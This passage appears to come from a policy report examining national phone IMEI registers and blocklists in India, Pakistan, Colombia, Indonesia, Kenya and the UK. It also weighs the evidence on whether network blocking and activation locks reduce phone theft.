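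The checks protect buyers from legal risk as well as a wasted purchase. In *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), the Ministry of Communications warned that people who bought stolen or blacklisted phones could become abettors in a crime.

### The offence of tampering

Changing an IMEI is a crime under India's Telecommunications Act 2023, with maximum penalties of three years in prison and a fine of 5 million rupees. The dashboard describes the ban in terms close to those of the British law of 2002. Only the manufacturer may alter a phone's IMEI, and the ban also covers people who knowingly use, make, trade in or possess hardware or software set up for altering IMEIs.

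It is much less clear how often anyone faces these penalties. The Press Information Bureau's list of results includes disconnected phone lines, disabled WhatsApp accounts and blacklisted senders of bulk text messages, but no prosecutions or convictions for tampering. The ministry's October 2026 totals, as IANS reported them, don't include any either. The British government, by contrast, told Parliament of three convictions within a year of its law taking effect. Without similar figures for India, there is no way to tell whether repair shops and dealers have any reason to fear the law.

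### The order to put the app on every phone

On 28 November 2025 the telecoms department sent phone makers an order that it did not publish. Reuters' *India orders smartphone makers to preload state-owned cyber safety app* (2025) revealed the order on 1 December, and the ministry issued a press release the same day. Manufacturers and importers had 90 days to install the Sanchar Saathi app on all new phones for the Indian market. They had to make the app visible during first setup and ensure that its functions were "not disabled or restricted". They also had to try to add it to phones already in shops and warehouses through software updates.

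The ministry justified the order by citing the danger from duplicate and altered IMEIs. It said the authorities find it hard to act against an IMEI that several phones are using in different places. It also pointed to the large second-hand market, where buyers could use the app to check a phone before paying for it.

The lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Reuters that the order removed users' consent "as a meaningful choice". The digital rights group SFLC.in argued that it probably failed the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 test for intrusions on privacy. Under that test, a measure must be necessary as well as lawful, and people could already reach the same services through the web portal and helplines. Waghre (2025), in *India Oversteps and (Partially) Backtracks on Plans to Intrude into Mobile Devices*, reported concerns that the app asked for more permissions than its purpose required. He also feared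 that requiring one app would set a precedent for requiring more intrusive ones. Opposition politicians accused the government of planning to snoop on the public.

Manufacturers also objected. A source told Reuters that Apple's internal rules prohibit installing a government app before a phone is sold. Mathrubhumi, citing a later Reuters report, wrote that Apple did not plan to comply.

The government answered that the app was voluntary. According to the Press Information Bureau's account of 2 December, the app becomes active only after the user registers, and the user can delete it at any time. The Bureau also said that the app collects as little personal information as possible and shares data only with law enforcement, when the law requires it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group, replied that the order's wording contradicted the promise about deletion, as reported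 in DT Next's *Directive says Sanchar Saathi app shouldn’t be disabled or restricted*. The foundation was right that the order did not mention a right to delete the app, and a manufacturer told to prevent restrictions on the app's functions could reasonably have concluded that it should prevent removal too.

On 3 December, the government withdrew its order to pre-install the Sanchar Saathi app. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) said that compulsion was no longer needed because of the app's "increasing acceptance", citing 600,000 people who had registered to download it in one day, ten times the usual number. But that day came during a national argument about the app, so the surge may owe as much to publicity as to trust. Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) attributed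 the reversal to concerns about privacy and surveillance.

The order's legal status remained unclear. Waghre pointed out that a press release is not binding and that the government had not formally revoked the order. ThePrint's *Modi govt's Sanchar Saathi U-turn after backlash* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation recommended "cautious optimism, not closure" until the government published a formal direction. A lawyer had meanwhile filed a request under India's freedom of information law. TaxGuru's *Transparency Dispute Over Government App Pre Installation Directions* (2025) reproduces the department's reply of 27 December, which withheld the information and referred the lawyer to the press release for confirmation that installation was not mandatory.

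The dispute also raised the question of whether the register needs an app on the phone. The tracing procedure suggests that it doesn't, because the network obtains the IMEI when the phone tries to connect, with or without the app, even if a thief has wiped the phone. Waghre cites a contrary argument by the researcher Srinivas Kodali that the app has to be on the phone to send the CEIR the information that reveals a theft, so deleting it could defeat the system. Owners can report a loss through the portal or the police, and buyers can check an IMEI by text message, so installing the app on every phone would mainly have made more people aware of these services. This is close to the reason the ministry gave when it withdrew the order.

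The register's figures don't show that the app was essential either. Reuters, using government figures, credited the app with helping to recover more than 700,000 phones, but about 296,000 of them had been returned before the app existed. Recoveries then rose to more than 75,000 a month in 2026, although installation wasn't compulsory. The nearly 30 million downloads Modi cited that November equal only about 4% of the 735 million smartphones in India in mid-2025.

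## National registers that admit only listed phones

India's central register mainly refuses phones that somebody has reported. Turkey, Pakistan, Colombia and Indonesia required a phone to be on an official list to stay connected. Kenya has tried to do the same, and its regulator has spent much of the past decade defending the idea in court.

An allowlist can catch smuggled phones, which nobody reports to a blocklist. It is less useful against theft, because a phone stolen from its owner in Bogotá is already on Colombia's list of permitted phones and keeps working until someone adds it to the blocklist. In theft cases, the allowlist helps only with phones that thieves bring in from abroad or give a new IMEI that isn't on the list.

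### What governments wanted from the list

Colombia wanted to reduce phone theft. In a 2011 resolution, its communications regulator, the CRC, cited an industry count of 2.1 million phones stolen in 2009 and police records showing a rise of 900,000 by the end of 2010.

Indonesia was more concerned with trade. Its industry minister, Agus Gumiwang Kartasasmita, said the register should reduce illegal phones, ensure that importers paid tax and help a domestic phone industry grow, according to *Menperin Berinisiatif Bongkar Kasus IMEI Ilegal* (2023), a report on the news site Koranmadura.com.

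Pakistan's phone registration system had several purposes. *PTA’s new plan could see smuggled, stolen mobile phones blocked in country* (Hanif, 2017) described a plan to combat both tax evasion and theft. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's statement of purpose in *Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System* refers to legal devices, better service, security and intellectual property. The regulator's slides from June 2023 also described using GSMA's data to identify counterfeits (Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, 2023).

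According to accounts of Turkey's register, it has reduced theft, raised tax revenue and narrowed the current-account deficit. The deficit depends on how many phones the country imports and has little to do with theft, so a government that counts a smaller deficit as a success is using the register partly as trade policy.

### Who enters a phone

Indonesia has four official routes onto its list, according to the police officer in charge of cybercrime there, in ANTARA's *Kejahatan IMEI ilegal 10 hari rugikan negara Rp353,7 miliar*. Manufacturers and commercial importers register phones through the industry ministry, and people who buy a phone abroad register it through customs. Mobile operators can register a foreign tourist's phone for 90 days, and the communications ministry registers the phones of state guests.

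The other countries also separate commercial imports from phones that people bring in themselves. The Kenyan entry in this table describes a 2024 plan that the High Court later struck down.

| Country | Phones imported for sale | Phones that travellers bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Company obtains a certificate from the regulator | Owner registers, up to five phones a year |
| Colombia | Importer registers them during customs clearance | Owner registers through a mobile operator |
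| Indonesia | Importer registers them through the industry ministry | Owner registers through customs |
| Kenya (2024 plan) | Importer uploads IMEIs to the tax authority's portal | Traveller declares the phone on arrival |

Pakistan exempts a visitor's phone for as long as it uses a foreign SIM, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *PTA Device Identification Registration Blocking System (DIRBS)*. The exemption didn't help Pakistanis living abroad who came home for a few weeks and bought a local SIM. The tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, later introduced temporary registration for them and for foreign visitors. It covers one handset and requires a passport number, travel dates, a SIM in the applicant's name and the phone's IMEI.

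A legal phone can also become unlisted after a repair, if a replacement part gives it a new IMEI. Turkey required repaired phones to keep their original IMEI, which would have spared owners from registering again, although GSMA doesn't connect this rule with the register.

### How Pakistan's DIRBS classifies a phone

Pakistan's Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS) uses mobile operators' records. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's operating procedure, *DIRBS SOP 2017* (2017, amended in 2019), requires every operator to upload a file by 11 a.m. each day. The file lists each IMEI that connected to the operator's network, the SIM identities and phone numbers used with it, the dates it connected and the generation of network it used.

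DIRBS then checks that GSMA allocated each IMEI, that no other phone is using it, that nobody has reported the phone lost or stolen, and that the regulator has certified the phone as meeting its technical standards. The result depends on when the phone first appeared on a Pakistani network.

| What DIRBS finds | Phone in use by 15 January 2019 | Phone first used later |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all four tests | Stays connected | Stays connected |
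| Valid and unique, but not certified | Accepted automatically | 60 days to register, then blocked |
| IMEI not allocated by GSMA | Tied to its present SIMs | Blocked after one day |
| IMEI also on another phone | Tied to its present SIMs | Blocked, unless the owner proves the phone is the original |
| Reported lost or stolen | Blocked | Blocked |

Because of the 60-day period, a new phone can connect without first being checked against an allowlist. DIRBS detects the phone in the next day's file, and the owner gets a text message with a deadline. If the owner does nothing, the IMEI goes on the blocklist. The regulator sends that list to all operators daily, and they have 24 hours to load it into their Equipment Identity Registers. The network is technically still using a blocklist, but it acts as an allowlist because DIRBS adds every phone that isn't registered in time.

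This design is convenient for travellers and for people who didn't know the rule. It also gives the buyer of a smuggled phone about two months of service.

#### Pairing a phone with a SIM

Phones with invalid or duplicate IMEIs were already in use when DIRBS started, and the regulator decided not to cut them off. Between 10 May 2018 and 15 January 2019, the system paired each of these IMEIs with the SIM identities used with it. It put the IMEI on the blocklist and the pairs on a separate "exception list". When a phone's IMEI is on the blocklist, the operator's register admits the phone only if the exception list pairs that IMEI with the SIM in the phone.

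DIRBS lets existing clones stay on the network for what the procedure calls their useful life, but it blocks new ones. Suppose three people in Lahore had phones with the same copied IMEI in December 2018. DIRBS would have paired the IMEI with all three SIMs on an exception list, so each owner would have kept service. If a counterfeiter put that IMEI into a fourth phone in 2020, the buyer's SIM would not be on the list and the network would refuse the phone.

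Pairing also protects these phones against theft, probably by accident. If a thief takes one and inserts another SIM, it won't connect, even if the owner never reports the theft. A certified phone, by contrast, works with any SIM until someone reports it stolen. A thief could get round the pairing by changing the phone's IMEI to one that DIRBS accepts.

India's override list, described earlier, works similarly but applies to an IMEI only after a victim has asked for a block, whereas Pakistan created its pairs in advance for every bad IMEI on its networks. The regulator also limited each SIM to ten such IMEIs, presumably to stop traders from using one SIM to legitimise many counterfeits.

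An owner who loses a SIM or moves from 3G to 4G can have the pair updated if the phone number stays the same. An owner generally can't transfer a phone with an invalid IMEI to someone with another number, so the phone has almost no resale value in Pakistan.

#### When the original phone has a duplicate

The regulator treats a duplicate differently if the phone is genuine and someone has copied its IMEI. The owner must send an identity document, the original invoice and warranty card, and photographs of the phone and its box. Staff compare these with the network's records. If the box describes a 4G phone, and the records show one user connecting over 4G and another only ever over 2G, the 4G user probably has the original.

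Even an owner who proves that their phone is genuine ends up with a restricted phone. The regulator puts the IMEI on the blocklist and pairs the phone with the owner's SIM, as it did with the old counterfeits. The owner can sell the phone, but must apply to pair it with the buyer's SIM, which takes two or three days. An innocent second-hand buyer may not have the invoice. The procedure gives the deadline as 15 days in the section on duplicates but as one day in the standard text message.

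#### The amnesty and the tax figures

The cut-off date apparently moved. The foreign ministry's notice protected phones in use by 1 December 2018, but the regulator's amended procedure uses 15 January 2019.

The amnesty benefited smugglers as well as ordinary owners. During the first phase, anyone who asked about a valid but unused phone got a message telling them to insert a SIM and make a call or send a text, after which DIRBS would register the phone automatically. A dealer could register an entire stock of smuggled but genuine phones this way before the deadline, because the ten-IMEI limit applied only to phones with bad IMEIs.

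Pakistan's import and customs figures from those years are therefore poor evidence of what DIRBS achieved. The Federal Board of Revenue's *Mobile Devices Regularization* ties registration to customs rules and duties, so one would expect duty revenue to rise if smugglers' customers began to pay. But dealers who activated their stock early would have had less to import in the following months, and then more once the stock ran out. Revenue would also rise if the government raised the duty, the rupee fell or people bought more expensive phones. Growth in local assembly would reduce imports of finished phones even if smuggling stayed the same.

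The operators' daily files list every IMEI that appears on a Pakistani network for the first time, so the regulator could use them to calculate what share of new phones were registered within 60 days and what share it blocked. A growing registered share would come much closer than a growing tax total to showing that smuggling had fallen, although cloned IMEIs would still distort it.

### Colombia kept its list but dropped one of its tests

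Colombia keeps two central databases, a positive list of permitted phones and a negative list of blocked phones. For the initial registration in 2012, operators entered their contract customers' phones after verifying the owners' details, according to Ámbito Jurídico's *CRC expide Resolución que amplía el plazo al 1 de Octubre*. Owners could register phones themselves from 1 October. More than 31 million IMEIs were added to the positive list that year.

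From August 2016, stricter rules required a phone to be on the positive list, have a valid and unaltered IMEI, and be of a type the regulator had approved, according to Ámbito Jurídico's (2016) report on the regulator's announcement. When an operator found an unregistered phone, the user had 15 days to register it before the operator blocked it (CRC 2016).

*Ensayo y error* (Castañeda, 2020), a study for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, reports the regulator's counts of blocked IMEIs, obtained through information requests. This table gives most of these counts, in millions.

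| Year | Stolen | Not registered | Invalid IMEI | Type not approved | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.11 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 1.03 | 2.45 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 1.10 | 2.35 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 1.26 | 2.67 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 2017 | 1.31 | 2.36 | 1.39 | – | – |
| 2018 (to October) | 1.02 | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.51 |

Colombia's government justified its blocking system by the need to stop theft, but from 2014 on, the country blocked more IMEIs because they were unregistered than because they were reported stolen. Over the whole period, it blocked about 11.7 million for non-registration and 6.8 million for theft. In the first ten months of 2018, reported thefts accounted for less than a fifth of all blocks.

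The 11.7 million weren't all smuggled phones. Many owners had probably not done the paperwork, and the figures include phones that operators later unblocked. A phone with two SIM slots can also count twice. Castañeda concludes that the system was better at enforcing its own requirements than at acting on theft, and he found no trend in the theft figures. He also criticises the government for starting without clear objectives, indicators or a plan for deciding whether to end the scheme.

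The counts are uncertain. Castañeda got a second set from the operators' association, supposedly drawn from the same central database. It shows 1.41 million stolen phones in 2014, over a third more than the regulator's figure.

#### Why the list survived

According to *Acciones interinstitucionales contra el hurto a celulares*, by 2019 the regulator was planning to simplify or remove measures that had harmed consumers and businesses, and decisions about the positive list in particular were expected. When the regulator returned to the question in 2025, Samsung (2025) argued that simplifying the list would breach a legal mandate and make it easier for international gangs to bring stolen phones back into use with cloned IMEIs. Samsung also had a commercial interest in keeping the list, which hinders traders who import its phones unofficially.

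The regulator kept the list. In June 2026 the CRC (2026) confirmed in a letter to a police officer that unregistered phones were still subject to blocking. A 2015 government decree probably explains much of this. It requires operators to block imported phones that are missing from the positive list (CRC, 2015), so the regulator could not easily have scrapped the list alone.

It did drop the requirement for type approval. Under a resolution that took effect on 1 October 2025, operators may no longer block a phone for being a model the regulator has not approved. This had always been the test least relevant to theft, since a person can own a phone of an unapproved type. Castañeda had called type approval one of the most expensive and complicated steps for users.

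Claro, one of the operators, kept applying the old rule. In December 2025 the CRC (2025) wrote to Claro after a surge of complaints from customers who couldn't register their phones because the phones lacked type approval. The regulator told Claro to register the phones and to stop texting customers that they would lose service.

The police officer asked in his letter what to do with someone carrying a phone blocked for non-registration, and whether he could fine the person, seize the phone or destroy it. Stolen and unregistered phones are in the same negative database, with different reason codes. The regulator replied that the two reasons were legally distinct, and that the owner of an unregistered phone could still register it and have it unblocked within 60 hours. It left the question of penalties to the police.

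The CRC explained in another letter that operators may also delete entries for lost and stolen phones after three years, even if the phones haven't been recovered. If one of these phones then shows up on a network, operators block it again as a "repeat" case. Deletion keeps the list from growing indefinitely, and the repeat block means a thief gains little by waiting.

### Genuine phones with fraudulent entries in Indonesia

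Indonesia began fully enforcing its IMEI controls at 10 p.m. on 15 September 2020, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Gov't Implements IMEI Control for Telecommunication Devices* (2020). From then on, a phone whose IMEI was missing from the central register got no mobile service. Entries in the register were therefore worth money, and two years later people were selling them.

In July 2023 the national police announced the arrest of six people over 191,965 IMEIs that had entered the register unlawfully between 10 and 20 October 2022. The suspects were four private phone suppliers, an industry ministry official and a customs official, according to Cpiet (2023), *Criminal Investigation Board of INP Arrests 6 Suspects in Illegal IMEI Cases*, on the police's news site. The industry ministry had complained to the police. ANTARA, the state news agency, gives the number of IMEIs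 as 191,995, a figure the police also used later.

According to the police, the suspects skipped the approval process and put the IMEIs straight into the register. Online sellers were meanwhile offering, in the ministry's name, to unblock phones. The suspects faced charges of unlawful computer access, data manipulation and money laundering. These allegations, made at the time of arrest, don't establish what each of the six did.

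The police put the loss to the state at 353.7 billion rupiah, based on an income tax rate of 11.5%. That is about 1.84 million rupiah in tax per IMEI, which implies that the police valued the phones at an average of 16 million rupiah, then roughly $1,000. *Illegal IMEI Case in Indonesia* (Atmoko, 2023) reported in its headline that most were iPhones, which fits this value.

A smuggled iPhone can have its original IMEI, unique and properly allocated by the GSMA, and still have a false entry in the register. The network lets the phone connect because its IMEI is listed. Stronger protection against reprogramming would not prevent this fraud, since the IMEI was never changed. To find the fraud, someone has to compare the register with import permits and tax payments, or notice that an official account has been adding about 19,000 phones a day without the usual approvals.

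The industry and communications ministries, customs and the mobile operators could all access the register, according to VOI's *Minister Of Industry Admits That IMEI's Governance Of Registration Still Needs To*. The industry minister acknowledged that registration needed to be better managed, and set up a task force with members from many agencies.

Divided control also made it harder to correct the entries. According to a summary by the Italian trade agency ICE (2023), the industry ministry asked the register's manager to deactivate the suspect IMEIs but had not agreed on this with the police. Only the manager and the operators could switch a phone off. On 1 August the police were still discussing a shutdown with the other parties (Cpiet, 2023, *Police to Shutdown 191.995 Illegal IMEI Phones*). By then the phones had been on the market for months. The police opened a help post for buyers,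 which ANTARA described as a service for victims.

Phone smuggling continued. In July 2026, prosecutors accepted the completed case files on three people suspected of smuggling phones from China, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Three Suspects of Illegal Mobile Phone Smuggling Have Completed Investigation* (2026). The case doesn't show whether the register reduced smuggling.

### Kenya's dispute over access to phone records

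Kenya was much harsher than Pakistan on phones already in use. Its Communications Authority and the operators had disconnected 1.89 million counterfeit and stolen handsets by 30 September 2012. Some handset dealers sued and lost.

Counterfeiters then began copying genuine IMEIs into their phones, which let the phones pass a check against GSMA's data, according to the regulator's account in the Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Communications Authority of Kenya v Okiya Omtata Okoiti* (2020). The regulator also faced a growing number of SIM boxes, which take international calls from the internet and feed them into the mobile network as local calls, avoiding licence fees and taxes.

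In 2016 the regulator proposed a central Device Management System that would maintain a list of permitted IMEIs, identify counterfeit and substandard phones, share reports of stolen ones and detect SIM boxes. The regulator hired a contractor and asked the operators to connect their networks.

#### The privacy claim and the reply

The activist Okiya Omtatah went to court in 2017, arguing that the system would let the government listen to calls, read texts and examine mobile money transactions, and that the regulator had not consulted the public. Safaricom, the largest operator in the case, with more than 25 million subscribers, supported him. It wanted to know whether the contractor would have unrestricted access to call records, locations and payment information.

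The regulator replied that it wanted only each user's IMEI, SIM identity and phone number, and did not intend to eavesdrop. It said the case was premature because the design was unfinished and talks with the operators were continuing. The contractor presented a letter in which the system's manufacturer stated that the equipment could not be used to spy on calls, messages or payments.

The regulator had undermined this reply in a letter of 31 January 2017, which proposed discussing how the system would obtain call data records as well as the three numbers. Such records can show who called whom and when, but not what they said. The regulator may have asked for them because they would help find SIM boxes, which have unusual calling patterns.

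A phone register can work without full call records. Pakistan's operators upload files containing only the date, IMEI, SIM identity, phone number and network type from their call records, so DIRBS can check for duplicates without data on whom anyone called. The files still give the state a daily record of which phone each subscriber used. Kenya's dispute might have been narrower if the regulator had specified a similar file in advance and dealt with SIM boxes separately.

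#### The rulings

The High Court sided with Omtatah in April 2018. It held that the plan threatened subscribers' privacy and lacked adequate public participation, and it barred the regulator from connecting the system to the networks.

Two years later, the Court of Appeal set those orders aside. It found no credible evidence that the system was meant to spy, and noted that much of Omtatah's petition relied on newspaper reports. It accepted that the regulator wanted access to configure the system, and that consultation was continuing. This was a charitable reading, since the regulator had written on 6 February 2017 that installation and integration had begun. The court still ordered the regulator to finish the consultations and put the system's guidelines to the public. The legal scholar Charles Khamala criticised the ruling for lifting a ban on generalised surveillance.

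The Law Society of Kenya took the case to the Supreme Court, which dismissed it on 21 April 2023 without deciding the privacy question. The court held in *Law Society of Kenya v Communications Authority of Kenya* that the society had no standing to appeal because it had not been a party in the lower courts. Omtatah's cross-appeal failed as a result. The litigation ended with the Court of Appeal's orders in force, which allowed the regulator to continue with the Device Management System on condition that it consulted.

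#### A second attempt, through the tax authority

In October 2024, the Communications Authority announced a different scheme. From 1 January 2025, importers and assemblers would have to upload their phones' IMEIs to a portal run by the Kenya Revenue Authority, and operators could connect a phone only after checking it against the tax authority's list. The aim was now openly to collect tax, and the Kenya Revenue Authority's *Device Identification and Registration (DIR) System* describes it as ensuring that tax is declared and paid.

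The constitutional rights group Katiba Institute challenged the notices. The government argued that an IMEI is a technical identifier that reveals nothing personal. In *Katiba Institute v Communications Authority of Kenya & 2 others* (2025), a judge of the High Court of Kenya disagreed and held that an IMEI becomes personal data as soon as someone can associate it with a person, for example through a registered SIM. He quashed both notices on 18 July 2025 and prohibited state agencies from acting on them.

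The lack of rules counted heavily against the government. The Communications Authority had not named the law it relied on, and the tax authority had promised guidelines only "in due course". The judge therefore could not assess whether the intrusion was limited or justified. Nobody had explained what would happen to an IMEI in the tax database after a customer bought the phone and put a SIM in it. A statute that required the tax authority to delete or isolate the numbers after the first sale might have fared better, though the judge also warned in broad terms about state control over citizens. The Communications Authority has appealed, according to Nation's *Communications Authority appeals quashing of directive to submit mobile phone IMEI numbers*.

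### What a comparison of countries can establish

The Indonesian case shows that people with access can corrupt a register, and Kenya's experience after 2012 shows how counterfeiters may respond to a check on model codes. Neither shows how often these problems occur. Registers that lead to arrests and lawsuits leave more documents than those that don't, so they may be over-represented in the public evidence.

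A comparison like this cannot estimate the average effect of a register. Colombia acted when reported thefts were rising, and they might have fallen from that peak anyway. Pakistan tied its system to new customs procedures, so it is hard to separate the effect of blocking phones from the effect of collecting duty differently. An estimate would need counts made the same way before and after the change, and counts from similar places that had not introduced a register. Colombia could have produced some of this evidence by enforcing registration in a few regions first, but it applied the rules to the whole country.

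## Whether blocking reduces phone theft

Operators block a phone only after it has been stolen, so blocking can reduce theft only by discouraging later thefts. It may do so if thieves earn so little from blocked phones that some of them stop. The number of phones blocked doesn't measure this effect. A country could block a million phones a year without preventing any thefts because its thieves sell everything abroad, and a low number could mean that thieves have given up. Measuring the effect requires counting thefts and estimating how many there would have been without the blocklist.

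The thief doesn't usually lose money when a phone is blocked either. Darren Scates of the Metropolitan Police told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in June 2025 that stolen phones sold for £300 to £400 on London's streets, compared with £1,000 to £1,300 new. Once the thief has been paid, the block is a problem for the handler who bought the phone, so it deters the thief only if handlers start paying less.

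Suppose a handler can sell a working stolen phone for £500 and a blocked one for £100 as parts. If operators block a quarter of his phones before he sells them, he gets an average of £400 per phone and can still pay the thief £300. If they block 80%, he gets an average of £180 and would lose money paying that much. Deterrence therefore depends on what share of stolen phones operators block, and how quickly.

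Some thieves can profit without reselling the phone. GSMA's *Phone Theft White Paper* (2024) lists identity theft and extortion among the motives, and a thief who has emptied the owner's bank account can throw the phone away. In November 2024, British courts convicted four members of a phone-smuggling network who had also got into victims' bank and cryptocurrency accounts. The police estimated that they took about £5.1 million from those accounts, a loss that a blocklist would not have prevented.

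### Britain's shared register and the 2006 charter

A 2001 Home Office study estimated that thieves stole 710,000 phones a year in the UK. According to GSMA, this prompted the law against reprogramming and the industry's work on blocking. The government also added questions about phone theft to its national crime survey, which can count thefts that victims never report to the police. Farrell's 2015 review relied heavily on British evidence because few other countries had reliable data.

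In 2006 all the UK's network operators signed a Crime Reduction Charter. According to Farrell, they committed to sharing their blocklists with one another within 48 hours and to blocking at least 80% of stolen handsets. GSMA, which hosted the shared register, instead describes the 48 hours as the time limit for blocking a reported phone on every British network.

The 80% presumably refers to reported phones, since an operator can't block a phone it hasn't heard about. If owners reported three-quarters of stolen phones and operators blocked 80% of those, 60% of all stolen phones would be blocked. Farrell thought operators should have promised to block every reported phone. He also suggested that insurers could encourage reporting by offering lower premiums to customers who provide their IMEI.

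The industry's own crime forum evaluated the charter in 2007 and claimed success. Farrell wanted an independent evaluation with a transparent method. Nobody knew how often operators failed to block a phone after its owner had reported it, he wrote, and researchers could find out by posing as customers. He also wanted each operator's blocking rate published so that customers could compare them. His objection is fair, since the companies were judging their own performance. But even an independent finding that operators had met both targets would show only that they blocked phones promptly, not that fewer phones were stolen.

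A better test would compare thefts of phones with thefts of similar goods that operators can't block, such as laptops and tablets without a cellular connection. Thieves take these from the same bags and cars. If phone thefts fell after a country introduced a blocklist and laptop thefts did not, blocking would be a more plausible explanation than better policing. Canada and the United States adopted blocklists in 2013, so researchers could also compare them with countries that adopted them later or never.

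Such comparisons can exaggerate the benefit if thieves move to less protected targets. Dion Price, the chief executive of Trustonic, which locks phones remotely for operators and retailers, said one Mexican company was losing 35% of the phones it sold on credit to missed payments, fraud and theft. After it started using Trustonic's locks, the losses fell to less than 1% within 18 months. But Price said that when one company in a country adopts the locks, thieves usually take six to nine months to realise that its phones are worthless, and then steal from its competitors. He said thefts fall across the country only once the competitors have locks too.

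Price sells the product, and his figure doesn't separate theft from unpaid debts. His account of thieves moving on is more credible, because he is acknowledging a limit to what one customer can achieve with the product. Farrell was less worried about such displacement. He cited a 2009 review that found little or none in most good crime-prevention schemes, and he expected the phone industry to use displacement as an excuse for doing nothing. He also pointed to car theft, which fell by about three-quarters in many rich countries as manufacturers improved security. That example supports building protection into every new product more than it supports a list that depends on owners to report thefts and on hundreds of operators to act.

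### Why a steady theft rate doesn't settle the question

GSMA reported in 2025 that operators using its Device Registry record thefts equal to about 1% of their active subscribers each year, and that this rate has stayed steady. The number of thefts has grown because there are more phones. GSMA says anti-theft measures worked, but the rate did not fall because criminals became more sophisticated. The steady rate could also mean that blocking had no effect.

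The figure supports neither conclusion, partly because it depends on what owners report. Some people report a lost phone as stolen, and others invent a theft to claim on their insurance. Suppose an operator has 10 million subscribers and receives 100,000 reports a year, half of them for real thefts. If real thefts fell from 50,000 to 30,000 while reports of lost phones rose from 50,000 to 70,000, the rate would still be 1%, even though real thefts had fallen by 40%.

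Phones have also become much more attractive to steal. GSMA recalls that early thieves had little interest in a phone's contents, which were mostly contacts and text messages. A phone may now cost over £1,000 and give access to its owner's bank account. Without any protection, the theft rate might have risen to 2%, which would make holding it at 1% a considerable achievement, but it might equally have stayed at 1% without a blocklist. The 1% figure covers only operators that use the Registry, so it can't show how they compare with operators that don't block phones.

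### Stolen phones abroad

Too few operators joined the shared list for it to block stolen phones on most of the world's networks. According to an industry report cited by Farrell, only eight countries, including the UK, France and Italy, had all their operators connected to GSMA's database in 2012. Another 16 had some operators connected, covering between 16% and 86% of subscribers. The main destinations for stolen phones had little or no blocking.

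Even in 2025, only about 130 of roughly 800 operators took part, which GSMA called a "poor level of commitment". Some of those 130 still accepted phones stolen in particular countries. A stolen phone remains useful in a country if even one network there accepts it, because the buyer can choose that network's SIM.

For a long time, there was little evidence about where stolen phones went. The British operator O2 once gave foreign networks a copy of the UK blocklist and asked them to look for calls from the listed phones. The networks found phones from Britain around the world. The same research was apparently the source of a claim that 90% of handsets sold in Russia were stolen, which is hard to believe as a share of the whole market. Farrell called the work dated and urged caution, noting that an earlier study had found far less trafficking of stolen British cars than commentators expected.

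The London police got better evidence around the middle of 2024, when they gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where the phones had reconnected. Scates said about 75% had gone abroad, with about 28% going to Algeria and another 28% to China and Hong Kong. His colleague Commander James Conway said at the same hearing that about 75% of the exported phones had reconnected overseas. If both statements were true, only 56% of the stolen phones would have reconnected abroad. The later police figure of 78%, which BBC News described as phones connecting to overseas networks, is much closer to Scates's version.

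The sample is limited to phones whose IMEI the police knew. It would also miss phones that traders had broken up for parts or never switched on, because the companies could locate a phone only when it came online.

Criminal cases confirm that much of the export trade is organised. In December 2024, workers at a warehouse near Heathrow found a box of about a thousand iPhones bound for Hong Kong, almost all of them stolen. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown*, thieves received up to £300 for a phone that could sell for as much as $5,000 in China. Three handlers pleaded guilty in April 2026. The network in this case was accused of sending up to 40,000 phones to China. *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* puts that at about 40% of all phones stolen in London at the time.

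Scates thought blocking in Britain was probably why most stolen phones now went abroad. This is plausible, since a gang that could easily sell phones in London would have less reason to wrap them in foil and ship them to Algiers. But higher prices abroad could also explain the exports. GSMA says stolen phones sell at a premium in countries where the manufacturer has no official distribution, and that where import taxes are high, they can sell for 10% to 30% less than legal ones. At the Chinese prices the police quoted, exporting would be profitable even if every British network accepted the phones.

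If blocking did push the trade abroad, it may still have prevented some thefts, because exporting takes contacts, money and time that a teenager with one stolen phone doesn't have. It may also have shifted the trade to better organised criminals. The London data can't separate these effects because they include no figures from before British operators began blocking phones.

### Locks that work in any country

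Blocking worked poorly abroad, which was one reason for interest in locks controlled by the owner. Between about 2005 and 2008 the industry investigated ways to disable a stolen phone outside the area covered by blocklists, an idea it called Regional Theft Guard. It examined three designs in detail and gave up. All three needed a back door that criminals could also use. Thieves could also collude with shop staff, and it was hard to prove who owned a phone. Most phones at that time also had no internet connection for receiving a disable command.

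Smartphones removed that last obstacle. By June 2013, San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, was pressing for a "kill switch" that would permanently disable stolen Apple devices. According to *State and City Officials to Investigate Anti-Theft Practices of Cellphone Makers* (2013), he and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, were among the officials planning to investigate why manufacturers had not built one, and whether they had held back because theft victims buy replacements. Apple announced Activation Lock that week and introduced it later in the year.

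Activation Lock ties an iPhone to its owner's Apple account. A thief can erase the phone, but it then has to contact Apple's servers when it restarts, and it can't be set up without the owner's password. Android's equivalent, factory reset protection, requires the previous owner's credentials after a reset and is on by default. Unlike a blocklist, these locks don't need mobile operators to cooperate, so they still work if a phone is taken from London to Algeria or used only on Wi-Fi.

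The kill-switch bills that American legislators were considering in 2014 required that owners be able to restore a recovered phone. Farrell thought hackers might learn to undo the lock too. That year, GSMA's technical group published a common set of features for locating, disabling and restoring phones, but warned against a central kill switch, which could become an even greater danger to users if somebody misused it.

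By 2025, 91% of British iPhone users had Activation Lock switched on, according to Apple's Gary Davis, yet about 80% of the phones reported stolen in London were iPhones. Kit Malthouse, a member of the committee, told Davis that the lock was "very obviously" not working. The 80% figure is poor evidence that the lock was failing, because owners have more reason to report an expensive phone and the figure doesn't account for how common iPhones are. It also doesn't show how many iPhones thieves would have taken without the lock.

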